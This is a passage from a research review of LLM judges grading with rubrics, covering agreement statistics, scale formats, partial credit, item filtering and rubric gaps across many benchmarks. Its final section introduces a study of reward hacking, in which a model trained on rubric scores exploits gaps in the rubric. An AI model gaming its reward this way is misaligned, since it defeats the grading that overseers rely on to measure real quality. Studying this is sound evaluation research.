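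This left 2,034 easy and 1,452 hard items, about a sixth of the original number. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on "met" items and on "not met" items. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 83.0 |
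| o3 | | 84.8 |

GPT-4o, the judge in many earlier benchmarks, did little better than guessing on the hard items. Unlike on ProfBench, the choice of judge mattered a great deal, partly because the selection removed the items that are easy for every judge. The figures are therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a typical rubric.

The labels are also imperfect, because models supplied them. Two people checked a sample of 160 items and agreed with 85.0% of the labels (kappa 0.70). If about 15% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would score only about 85%, so the test can't reliably rank the best judges. o3 also has an unfair advantage on the hard set because it helped set the labels. In the first step, the researchers discarded any item on which all four judges made the same mistake, so the benchmark can't detect errors that judges share.

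Pan and colleagues found five types of item on which most judges did worse than on related types. These items ask whether a response stays on topic, has the right format, meets general requirements for quality, completes the task and keeps up an assigned role. All but format leave room for interpretation. Some format items are simple, such as "uses a bullet-point list", but the filter would have removed those because the judges would have agreed on them. Pan and colleagues suggest checking format with ordinary code instead. Individual judges also had their own weaknesses. GPT-4o was right on 61.3% of items about the order of content, while gpt-oss-120b was right on 94.7%.

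### Why the figures vary so much

Agreement seems to depend partly on how easy an item is to check, and it can vary widely within one study, even with the same judges and human graders. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus overall, but 0.97 on the item "No Referral" and 0.34 on "Embellishes". Readers can usually tell from the text whether a reply refers someone to professional help, but it is presumably much harder to tell when a reply starts to embellish a delusion. These items were the same for every conversation, so an item doesn't need to be specific to one question to be easy to check.

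Agreement among human graders also varies from item to item. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) studied automated essay scoring in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, using German students' answers to questions in economics and medicine. On a medical question about breathing problems on Mount Everest, agreement among three graders (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.97 on whether the answer listed a certain measure for acute care and 0.44 on how coherent the answer was. On another item about treatment, alpha was only 0.08, so a factual subject is evidently not enough to make an item checkable.

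**Alpha and kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is rare.** On another question in that study, the human graders agreed unanimously in 93% of cases on whether a student had made a serious attempt, but alpha was only 0.15 because nearly every student had made one. The same kappa paradox makes the two sets of HealthBench physicians look more different than they are. They agreed about equally often, 78% of the time in the original and 76% in the Japanese version. But the kappas are about 0.36 and 0.51, because 77% of items were marked "met" in the original and 48% in the Japanese version.

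A judge's measured accuracy depends on who the human graders are. The *Rubricon* team, who were not experts in the subjects, regraded 367 of the ProfBench items and agreed with the experts on 64.0% of them (kappa 0.28). GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts on 72.5% of the same items (kappa 0.46). If the team had used its own verdicts as the standard, it would have counted many of GPT-5 mini's correct verdicts as mistakes. Authors who grade with their own rubric may instead make their judge look more accurate than it is, since they and the judge both work from the authors' idea of what the items mean.

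**Whether graders worked independently.** HealthBench's test left the physicians' disagreements unresolved. Pan and colleagues had two people label each item separately and then discuss their differences, which should remove careless mistakes and make the labels a better standard. Having a second researcher check the first one's grading, as in HelpBench, is a good way to find errors. But because the second researcher sees the first one's verdicts, an agreement rate would partly measure how willing the second was to object. The same applies when people approve or reject a judge's verdicts instead of grading the answer themselves.

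How often a judge agrees with experts depends on which human verdict counts as correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviews 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time. In one study it discusses, one judge's verdicts on the same material matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

### How much do experts disagree, and about what?

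Agreement between humans is the natural baseline for all these figures. The judge in *BLUEX v2* had a higher kappa than the judges on ProfBench, but the two human reviewers agreed with each other (kappa 0.82) much more than either agreed with the judge, so the judge was clearly worse than a second person on an exam with a detailed marking scheme. HealthBench's judge had a much lower kappa but was about as good as a second physician.

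Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why physicians disagree so often. They first analysed the variance in the verdicts, meaning the differences in whether physicians marked a case "met" or "not met":

- 15.8% came from the criterion, since answers meet some criteria more often than others.
- 2.4% came from the physician, since some are more lenient than others.
- 81.8% was left over.

The analysis did not separate out the effect of the answer, so the remaining 82% of the variation includes cases where both physicians correctly passed a good answer and failed a bad one, as well as noise. A rough calculation can separate the two. When two people give yes-or-no verdicts on the same case, the variance between their verdicts is on average half their rate of disagreement. The physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which gives 0.11, and the total variance was 0.18. Disagreement over the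 same case therefore accounts for about 60% of the total variance, nearly all of it unrelated to how lenient each physician was in general. That leaves a little over a quarter of the 82% as real differences between answers.

The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed on a case, and no medical specialty clearly stood out. Missing information was the best clue to disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant details, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as when nothing was. One explanation is that physicians know how to grade an answer to a question that medicine hasn't settled, but make different assumptions about a patient whose details are missing. Even so, missing information explained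 only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise agreement much. Their data don't quite support this, because all 34 criteria are broad and shared by many conversations. If they are all about equally open to interpretation, replacing one with another will make little difference, but replacing them with specific items still might. In the essay study, where most items were about particular content, alpha between human graders ranged from about 0 to 1 across items.

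They also describe physicians' disagreement as a ceiling on the judge's performance, and *BLUEX v2* uses the same word for its reviewers' kappa of 0.82. But a judge can agree with a physician more often than two physicians agree with each other. Suppose that every case has a correct verdict and that each physician independently gets it wrong with probability $q$. Two physicians then disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. Setting this to 0.22 gives a $q$ of about 0.13, so a perfect judge would agree with a single physician 87% of the time, while two physicians agree only 78% of the time. On HealthBench's mix of verdicts, the perfect judge's macro F1 would be about 0.79, well above GPT-4.1's 0.709. A judge that agrees with a physician only as often as a second physician does therefore makes about as many mistakes as a physician. However, some disputed cases may have no correct verdict, and the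 idea of a perfect judge doesn't apply to them.

### Replacing one human grader

One way to test a judge is to check whether it agrees with a group of human graders as well as one of its members does. This is fairer than comparing the judge with a single label, which counts every difference as the judge's mistake. Baumartz and colleagues used the group test on 631 student answers, each graded by two to five trained people. They calculated alpha for the human group, replaced one person's verdicts with a model's, and calculated it again. If alpha stayed the same or rose, the model had agreed with the other graders at least as well as the person it replaced had.

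This accounts for how difficult a criterion is. If three people often disagree about whether an essay reaches a clear conclusion, a model can't always agree with all three, but it could still replace one of them without making the group less consistent.

The researchers tried 15 models that can run on a university's own computers, with various prompts. Eight of the 103 criteria are overall scores, one for each question. For 91 of the 103, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace a human grader without lowering alpha. A second test compared how well the model and each human grader match the rest of the group, with a small allowance for the model because human grading costs more. At least one combination passed this test for 90 criteria.

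These results are for the best combination, which the researchers chose using the same answers on which they report its success. With dozens of combinations and several people to replace, some would have succeeded by luck. Only 14.6% of the replacements they tried did not lower alpha, so a developer who picked a model and prompt without testing them would probably have made the group less consistent. A stronger test would be to choose the combination using one set of answers and evaluate it on another.

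The test is also easier to pass when the human graders disagree with each other. They reached an acceptable level of agreement on only 37 of the 103 criteria. For one economics question, their alpha on whether the answer reached a clear conclusion was 0.04, so almost any grader could have replaced one of them. Baumartz and colleagues point out that the test can also penalise a model for grading more accurately than the people, because this would lower the group's agreement.

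Despite these problems, the method is better than reporting a single kappa because it holds the judge to the same standard as a human grader. But it requires more human grading. The second test needs at least three human graders, and 94% of the cases in HealthBench's validation have only two.

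## Which features of rubrics and grading procedures change agreement?

Even with good rubric items, a developer has to decide whether verdicts have two levels or more, whether items include examples, and whether the judge grades items one at a time or all together. These choices can change agreement with human graders more than switching judges does, although part of the difference sometimes comes from how agreement is calculated.

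### Two levels or three

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, tested how partial credit affects agreement on long reports by three "deep research" systems, which search the web and write up what they find. Experts wrote 2,593 rubric items for 101 questions, and nine annotators graded the 303 reports. The verdict on each item was "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". The researchers then recalculated agreement with two levels by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The macro F1 between the annotators and three automated judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) was 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two.

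Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit makes grading more ambiguous. But a gap of this size can appear without any change in the verdicts. Suppose a judge and a human grade 100 items as follows:

| | Human: satisfied | Human: partially | Human: not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: satisfied | 42 | 8 | 5 |
| Judge: partially | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Judge: not | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The F1 scores for the three levels are 0.76, 0.30 and 0.56, which average to a macro F1 of 0.54. Merging "partially" with "not" turns 12 disagreements into agreements, and macro F1 rises to 0.74. Merging levels can only remove disagreements. It also removes the middle level, which had the lowest F1 and a third of the weight in the average.

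Macro F1 also counts a one-level disagreement as much as a complete reversal, whereas a weighted kappa can count a one-level disagreement as half a disagreement. For these 100 items, the weighted kappa is 0.45, close to the ordinary kappa of 0.47 after merging. The share of the published gap that would disappear this way depends on how many of the real disagreements were only one level apart.

Merging levels afterwards is also different from asking for a yes-or-no verdict, because a judge with no middle option has to choose yes or no. Merging is stricter on requirements than on faults, since a report gets no credit for a requirement it partially meets but isn't penalized for a fault it partially commits.

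Partial credit may still improve the total score, even if it makes individual verdicts harder to match. When Yu and colleagues removed it, their scores followed the quality ranking less closely. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, the three systems ranked in the same order with or without partial credit.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges rate each item from 0 to 10. The reference verdicts came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not from people. In all four settings, the larger of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, matched these verdicts less often when it gave ratings than when it answered true or false. Yet models trained on its ratings did better than models trained on its true-or-false answers in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings separate answers that would tie under true-or-false verdicts, and in this kind of training, models learn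 from differences between answers. The best format for training a model may therefore not be the best for checking whether an answer contains a particular warning.

### The numbers on the scale

A longer scale can work well for overall scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models graded 150 cases from six benchmarks on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10.

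This doesn't conflict with the higher agreement on two-level verdicts in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*. Li and colleagues let graders use decimals on every scale, so a 0-to-5 scale allowed a score of 3.7 and had far more than six levels. They therefore compared numeric ranges rather than the number of levels, and they did not test yes-or-no verdicts. Unlike macro F1, the intraclass correlation also penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The overall quality of an answer varies by degree, while a well-written rubric item usually concerns whether one thing is present.

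The differences between scales were small compared with those between tasks. On the 0-to-5 scale, the correlation was 0.905 for judging how similar two sentences were in meaning, but 0.517 for the open-ended questions of MT-Bench. The best scale also varied by task, and the 0-to-10 scale, which was the worst overall, was the best for MT-Bench. Each benchmark supplied only 25 cases, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

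The direction of a scale should make no difference. If the description of an excellent answer moves from 5 to 1, a judge that follows the descriptions will give an excellent answer a 1. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* with seven judges on five benchmarks. They reversed the numbers, kept the descriptions the same, and converted the scores back by subtracting them from 6 (or from 11 on a ten-point scale). They also ran the original scale twice for comparison, because judges don't always repeat their scores.

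On BiGGen Bench, which describes each score separately for every question, GPT-4o-mini repeated its own score 94% of the time, but its scores matched only 70% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 81% and 80%, so nearly all of its inconsistency was ordinary noise. Reversal lowered consistency in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and in 25 of them the drop was clearly larger than noise. Larger models were not always less sensitive to the reversal. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was more sensitive than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

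Sensitivity also varied by criterion. On BiGGen Bench, it was lowest on average for grounding, where a judge can check the answer against a supplied text, and among the highest for reasoning about what other people think. Kim, Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge relies more on the numbers when it has to work out its own standard, but safety items were also sensitive even though they often have explicit criteria.

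Averaging scores from the original and reversed scales brought the judge closer to human scores in 13 of 14 tests. The gains were small, at most 0.04 in Kendall's tau. The noise reduction from adding a second score probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. When Gemma 4 31B scored summaries again on the original scale, it gave the same score 98% of the time, so another run on that scale would have added little, but averaging in the reversed scores raised its tau from 0.394 to 0.408.

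The study did not cover yes-or-no verdicts, but a rubric with negative items requires a similar switch, because "met" is good on some items and bad on others. A judge that associates "met" with good answers could make more mistakes on the negative items. Developers can check for this by calculating agreement separately for positive and negative items.

### Examples and extra wording

In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, adding a few concrete examples in brackets to the rubrics, such as the name of a relevant policy or study, raised macro F1 by 1 to 4 points, depending on the system being graded and the number of levels. This supports the HelpBench practice of listing acceptable answers after "e.g.".

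Having a language model rewrite each item with added qualifiers and examples did much more harm, lowering macro F1 by 15 to 22 points. With two levels, macro F1 fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than chance. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting changed the items' meaning and emphasis.

Lengthening a rubric item can easily change what it requires by accident. The Tacoma Narrows rubric has an item that "names the shallow, solid girders along the deck as a weakness". A model might expand it to "clearly explains how the shallow, solid girders reduced stiffness and disrupted airflow, for example by describing vortices". An answer that only names the girders meets the original item but fails the new one. The annotators probably judged answers against the original wording. If so, a judge could apply the new item perfectly and still disagree with them. The drop in agreement would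 then reflect how much the rewriting changed the requirement, and would be little evidence about whether long items are hard to grade.

Having a model rewrite a rubric does not always lower agreement so much. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested a one-step rewrite whose instructions forbade new requirements, and found no detectable change in agreement with people on any of three datasets. The models and tasks were also different, so this instruction may not be the only reason for the different result.

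Huynh and colleagues tested examples and context more systematically, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. The essays came from three school assignments, one asking for a persuasive text and two for a response to a reading passage. Human graders had given each essay an overall score, and a separate dataset supplied human scores for four or five qualities, such as organisation and word choice. The researchers compared the original scoring instructions for these qualities with versions that added three graded essays (one good, one average and one poor) and background on the assignment.

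When GPT-4o graded each quality in a separate call, the edits significantly raised its agreement with people on all 13 combinations of assignment and quality. On word choice in the persuasive essays, for example, Kendall's tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama gained much less, and its agreement rose significantly on two qualities but fell significantly on three.

Including more graded examples did not consistently improve agreement. The original instructions for overall scores came with 10 to 18 graded essays, and the edited version kept only three. Cutting the rest lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.437 to 0.387 on the persuasive essays but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on one of the reading assignments. The examples for the persuasive essays explained their scores and those for that reading assignment did not, so the explanations may have helped more than the scores.

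The researchers also used InfoBench, which has yes-or-no questions written for each instruction. Adding examples barely changed GPT-4o's agreement on these questions, from 0.464 to 0.471. This is likely because the examples were answers to other instructions, graded on other questions, whereas the sample essays answered the same assignment as the essay being graded and were scored on the same qualities. A graded table of rock types does not show a judge what counts as a formal tone in an email. Examples inside a rubric item, as in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, avoid this problem because they show what would satisfy that item.

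### Yes-or-no items against one overall rating

InfoBench also produced the clearest result against question-specific items. Both judges graded the answers in the experts' two formats, an overall rating and the yes-or-no questions. The table gives Kendall's tau between judge and experts, first with both using the same format and then with the experts' overall ratings as the standard throughout:

| | Overall rating | Items, one call each | Items, all in one call |
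|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, same format | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4o, against overall ratings | 0.536 | 0.474 | 0.34 |
| Llama, same format | 0.470 | 0.445 | 0.166 |
| Llama, against overall ratings | 0.470 | 0.421 | 0.183 |

Huynh and colleagues had expected the specific questions to help. They suggest that the scoring was at fault, because it used the share of "yes" answers and ignored how important each question was. For example, if an instruction asks for a formal apology of 100 words in French, a formal apology of 100 words in English would meet three of the four conditions and score 75%, although an expert might reasonably give it 1 out of 5.

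This explanation doesn't work for the rows where both sides used the same format. There the experts' answers to the questions had no weights either, so the judge and the experts lost the same information. Those rows also compare each format with a different set of human labels, and one set may be easier to match than another.

Ties are one reason why they may differ. The experts' overall ratings were averages of three scores, which can take many values. Their yes-or-no answers were majority votes, which leave many more ties. The judges' scores were based on probabilities and would rarely tie. If a share $t$ of all pairs tie in the human grades and none tie in the judge's, the highest tau a judge can reach is

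$$\tau_{\max} = \sqrt{1-t}$$

A perfect judge could reach 0.89 with 20% of pairs tied, but only 0.71 with 50% tied. Some of the gap between 0.536 and 0.464 may therefore come from the human labels rather than the judge.

Using the overall ratings as the standard in both cases removes this difference, but the overall rating still does better, by 0.536 to 0.474 for GPT-4o. The loss of information about importance could explain this gap, since an expert can consider importance when giving an overall rating. The experts' own results support this explanation, because their share of "yes" answers had a tau of only 0.534 with their overall ratings, about the same as GPT-4o's overall rating had.

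The result is a good reason not to use the plain share of "yes" answers as a proxy for overall quality. It is weaker evidence against instance-level rubrics in general, because InfoBench's questions mostly restate the instruction and the study did not test weights or mandatory items.

On the essays, scoring each quality separately sometimes improved agreement. GPT-4o's overall scores for the persuasive essays had a tau of 0.437 with human scores, while its separate scores reached 0.45 to 0.50 on four of the five qualities. On both reading assignments, the overall score agreed with human scores more closely than any of the separate scores did. Huynh and colleagues note that the overall rubric for the persuasive essays was the most complicated of the three, so splitting it may have made the task easier. However, different people supplied the overall and separate human scores, so differences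 in the human labels could again explain part of the result.

Agreement among the experts mattered more than any of these edits. GPT-4o's tau with the three InfoBench experts was 0.792 when they all gave the same overall rating and 0.220 when all three ratings differed.

### One item at a time or the whole rubric

A judge can grade all rubric items in one call or each item in a separate call. Separate calls cost more because a 26-item rubric requires sending the answer 26 times. The usual reason for using them is to avoid the halo effect, in which a grader's impression of one quality influences its verdicts on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) grades items separately in its main tests.

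Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's tau on InfoBench was much higher with separate calls (0.464) than with a single call (0.167). With a single call, it answered "yes" far too often, while its verdicts from separate calls were distributed more like the experts'. On the essays, Llama did significantly better with separate calls on 11 of the 13 combinations of assignment and quality, while GPT-4o did better with separate calls on six and with a single call on four.

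Pathak and colleagues found the opposite on the 80 exam answers in object-oriented programming. One of their graders received the whole marking scheme at once, and another received one step at a time. They also measured leniency, the average difference between the judge's score and the human score as a share of full marks:

| | Whole scheme at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | +0.082 | −0.329 |
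| The same in marks out of 35 | +2.9 | −11.5 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.773 | 0.637 |
| Cohen's kappa, with marks in five bands | 0.598 | 0.302 |

Pathak and colleagues explain that a judge shown only one step gives no marks unless the code meets that step completely, whereas the human graders were fairly lenient. Harshness that affected every student equally would not lower tau, but the step-by-step grader also ranked the students less accurately.

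One possible reason is that steps in a program depend on each other. In an example from the paper, a student tried to create a list in a way that Java does not allow. The human graders deducted one mark for that step and gave full marks for the other eight, including "return the complete list of players". A judge that sees only the last step could fail it too, because the program never made a valid list. The judge cannot tell from that step alone that the student has already lost a mark for the mistake. The student would lose more marks if more steps depended on the early error.

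Zhang, Li and colleagues' results help to reconcile the two findings. When their smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, graded all items together, it marked items "true" more often at every position in the rubric, especially in the first half. It therefore correctly accepted more of the items that an answer met, but also wrongly accepted more of the items that the answer failed. GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts changed much less. Grading items together lowered accuracy, measured against the verdicts of stronger models, in seven of eight settings.

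So in all three studies, judges were more generous when they graded items together. Whether this improves agreement with human graders depends on how strict those graders were. InfoBench instructed graders to answer "yes" only if the text met the condition entirely, without even a minor inaccuracy. A generous judge matches that standard poorly, but it matches the lenient graders of the programming exam better. A very generous or very strict judge also ranks answers less accurately, because answering "yes" or "no" to nearly everything gives them similar scores.

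This is probably only part of the explanation. InfoBench's conditions are mostly independent, while the steps of a program are not, and the studies used different models and scoring methods. None of them graded the same answers both ways and compared the results with both a strict and a lenient group of human graders. Separate calls seem the safer default for independent items, especially with a small judge. When items build on each other, the judge should at least see the related ones. A developer can try both procedures on a small sample and compare the share of "met" verdicts with the human share, which would quickly reveal a gap like the 11.5 marks in the programming exam.

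### Explaining before or after the verdict

Zhang, Li and colleagues found that asking a judge for its verdict before its explanation produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. Many grading prompts use the opposite order so that the judge reasons before it decides. Compared with explaining first, giving the verdict first led judges to correctly identify more of the items that answers met but fewer of those they failed. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then give a verdict that matches it.

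Asking a judge to explain before it scores may also lower its agreement with human verdicts. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that HealthBench's official grading prompt, which asks for the explanation first, had a macro F1 of 0.619 with physicians, about 0.06 lower than a prompt that asked only for a score. The two prompts also differed in other instructions, so the order may not be the cause. A judge that scores first can still explain its score afterwards.

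### Leaving out disputed items

Another way to raise agreement is to remove the items on which judges disagree. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, give each item a score based on how often all the judges reach the same verdict. If they agree on $a$ of $n$ answers, the score is

$$\frac{a+1}{n+2}$$

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps an item from getting an extreme score when it has been judged on very few answers. An item with unanimous verdicts on 17 of 20 answers scores 18/22, or 0.82, and one with unanimous verdicts on 14 scores 15/22, or 0.68. At the strictest setting, the researchers kept only items that scored at least 0.80, then took the majority verdict on each. The method needs no human grades, but it needs at least three judges.

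On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human verdicts, filtering items without using human grades raised kappa between the judges' majority and the human graders from 0.604 to 0.743. This large gain came from changing which items counted; the judges did not get better at grading any particular item.

The filter's score also correlated only weakly (0.127) with agreement with human verdicts on the legal items. The correlation was 0.56 to 0.59 on financial reports, where the reference verdicts came from language models. The filter also could not detect leniency that the judges shared. They marked 56% to 63% of the legal items as met, while the human graders marked 47%. When all the judges are too lenient on an item, their verdicts are unanimous and the filter keeps the item.

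Filtering can remove a large part of a rubric. On the financial reports, it kept 286 of 624 items for one type of task and 81 of 195 for another. Whether this matters depends on which items the filter removes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges' verdicts on 931 items about research reports. Agreement was lowest on the "nice-to-have" items (kappa 0.477, compared with 0.566 and 0.532 for the two more important groups), which suggests that a filter would remove somewhat more of the minor items.

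On reports from the best of the three systems, however, the judges agreed least about the most important items, with a kappa of 0.314. A weak report often misses an essential point, which is easy to see, while a good one may cover it in a way that judges can dispute. Removing disputed items based on strong answers could therefore remove the items that matter most for comparing those answers. An expert should review disputed items before anyone deletes them, since some may be essential but badly worded. But in *Agreement Without Alignment*, rewriting the disputed items made judges agree more with each other on one of three datasets, and not detectably more with human graders on any of them.

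## When does better agreement fail to mean better grading?

Judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people, because a verdict depends on how a judge reads a rubric item, and several judges can share a reading that the experts did not intend. Even when judges and experts read every item the same way, the rubric may contain the wrong items.

### Clearer wording, but no closer to the experts

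In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim tested whether disagreement between judges could show which parts of a rubric to rewrite. They used three datasets with human scores: news summaries (SummEval), HealthBench's validation set and casual conversations (USR). The method had four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into separate clauses. HealthBench's 34 shared criteria stayed as they were.
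2. Five judges from three companies gave a verdict on every clause for a small sample of answers.
3. The researchers selected the clauses on which pairs of judges differed most often, and never more than half of them.
4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing the answers that had split the judges and the judges' reasons.

No human grades influenced the edits. The judges then scored the remaining answers with both the original and the edited rubrics. Han and Kim set their hypotheses and statistical tests before the main scoring began. The study used 129,770 requests to the judges.

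Rewriting any clause might raise agreement, for instance by adding examples. As a control, the same editor therefore rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those the method had not selected. If rewriting the disputed clauses raises agreement more than rewriting the random ones, the choice of clauses must be the reason.

| | Alpha between judges: original | Disputed clauses rewritten | Random clauses rewritten | Agreement with people: original | Disputed clauses rewritten | Random clauses rewritten |
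|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (Kendall's tau) | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench (macro F1) | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR (Spearman's correlation) | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069, while rewriting random ones left it almost unchanged. Agreement with the experts, measured by tau, did not improve. The 95% interval for the change is −0.037 to 0.021, so a large gain is unlikely but a small one is possible. On the other two datasets, alpha did not rise by the 0.05 that Han and Kim had required in advance. On all three, agreement with people was slightly higher after the random edits than after the targeted ones, but these differences could be due to chance.

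Judges can agree more and still grade worse. Suppose a clause requires an answer about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge to "explain the flutter", and experts accept an answer that describes the self-sustaining twisting. Three of five judges also accept it, but two reject it because it doesn't say where the energy came from, so only four of the ten pairs of judges agree. The editor then rewrites the clause to require the source of the energy, and all five judges reject the answer. All ten pairs now agree, but the majority verdict no longer matches the experts'.

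Disagreement can still show where the wording is unclear. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three experts and three judges gave verdicts on 4,052 pairs of a rubric item and a financial report. The judges disagreed on 616 pairs, and the experts also disagreed on 60% of those. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, then using a few human grades or the original grading instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

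The HealthBench result is a weak test of the method because the editor changed only five of the 34 criteria, and those five covered 15% of the graded cases. More importantly, all the rubrics in the study were shared across many answers. The study is therefore better evidence about repairing existing rubrics than about writing one for each question, where the writer can state the intended reading in the item from the start.

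Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. An answer meets one HealthBench criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a trial run, two judges passed an answer that consisted entirely of requests for more information. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the answer should fail but then marked the criterion as met.

### What a perfectly applied rubric can miss

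Suppose the judge makes no mistakes. An answer about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could still meet all four positive items, falsely state that the bridge was made of wood, and score 12 out of 12, because no item covers the bridge's material.

Nagl describes a study by Karp and colleagues in which language models took a Polish examination for membership of the board that hears appeals about public contracts. A language model grading with the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners gave the same judgments 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl suggests that a rubric should define in advance which errors are bad enough to fail an answer, but nobody has tested whether this would have helped here.

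A rubric can also reward an answer for mentioning the right things without connecting them. A law student has to state a rule, apply it to the facts and reach a result. If a rubric item checks only the result, a lucky guess earns the same credit as a sound argument. Nagl therefore recommends giving credit for the argument, which also protects a student who argues well for a different result. But graders may find it harder to agree on whether an argument is sound than on whether an answer names the right result.

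Agreement can conflict with validity, because the qualities graders agree on most easily can dominate the score. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed how three university students of Korean had graded six essays by school students and 24 by language models. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average, and 44.7% of that gap came from two criteria, spelling and suitable register, on which nearly all the models' essays got full marks. The school students had the highest or joint highest averages for natural phrasing and the two creativity criteria, but the graders agreed poorly on all three.

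Deleting those three criteria to make the rubric more reliable would increase the models' lead to about 23 points, because those were the criteria that favoured the students. The sample is very small, and all the essays shared one rubric, but deleting disputed items from an instance-level rubric could have the same effect.

### When several answers are right

Nagl explains that under German case law, an examiner may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, even if it differs from the official one, although a weakly argued solution can earn fewer points. Grading with a rubric drawn from one model solution can easily break this rule. In BenGER, a benchmark of German legal cases, an automated judge with a reference solution disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by a different line of reasoning.

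Adding a second path to the rubric is hard because the examiner has to make the two paths comparable. In an example from Nagl, a case raises question A, worth four points, and question B, worth six, which arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate argues well that the answer to A is no. If the total stays at ten points, this candidate can get at most 40%. If the grader leaves B out of the total, the candidate gets 100% for much less work. One possible fix is to add items for the arguments that a candidate needs in order to answer no.

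Experts sometimes disagree about the grading standard itself, as HealthBench's physicians often did. Nagl reports a study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues in which three examiners of Thai bar exam essays interpreted the grading rules differently where the rules left gaps. Of 26 automated judges, 22 gave scores in or near the range that fit the majority's interpretation. None reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. A test that only compared the judges' scores with the majority's would count this as a success.

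Using one expert's standard can be fair. German law lets examiners set their own standards, provided that they apply them equally to every candidate. Benchmark designers can do the same if they state whose standard they use. But readers would be wrong to assume that a low score means an answer is bad, because it may only mean that the rubric's author would have answered differently.

There are three common replies to these objections, and each solves part of the problem.

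Several experts who write rubrics independently will notice more of the acceptable answers than one expert would. But keeping only the items that all of them include, as in RubricBench, would remove a minority view. On contested questions, it is better to accept an answer that satisfies any one of them. The human grades used to test the judge should allow for this too. Nagl cites a finding that, when several labels were defensible, judges chosen for matching a single "correct" label performed up to 31% worse than they could have.

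The instructions for *LabOPBench* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions, require the scoring notes for each question to list every scientifically equivalent route to an answer, along with other acceptable wordings and corrective measures. This works for the routes that whoever writes the notes can foresee. Nagl recommends sending the examiner any answer that takes an unforeseen route, but found no study that tested an automated grader of legal answers on alternative solutions.

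Nagl suggests reserving up to a tenth of the points for an overall judgment of qualities that the items do not cover, such as a sound solution that nobody foresaw. The grader must give a written reason for awarding them. Keeping this share small limits the inconsistency that an overall judgment brings back into the grade, but it also limits how far that judgment can correct the item scores. In the Tacoma rubric, a tenth is about one point. A well-argued structural explanation of the collapse would lose eight points on the flutter and energy items, so it would score poorly even with the extra point.

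### When a model trains on the rubric

Gaps in a rubric matter more when its score is the reward in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect and separated the judge's errors from the gaps in the rubric.

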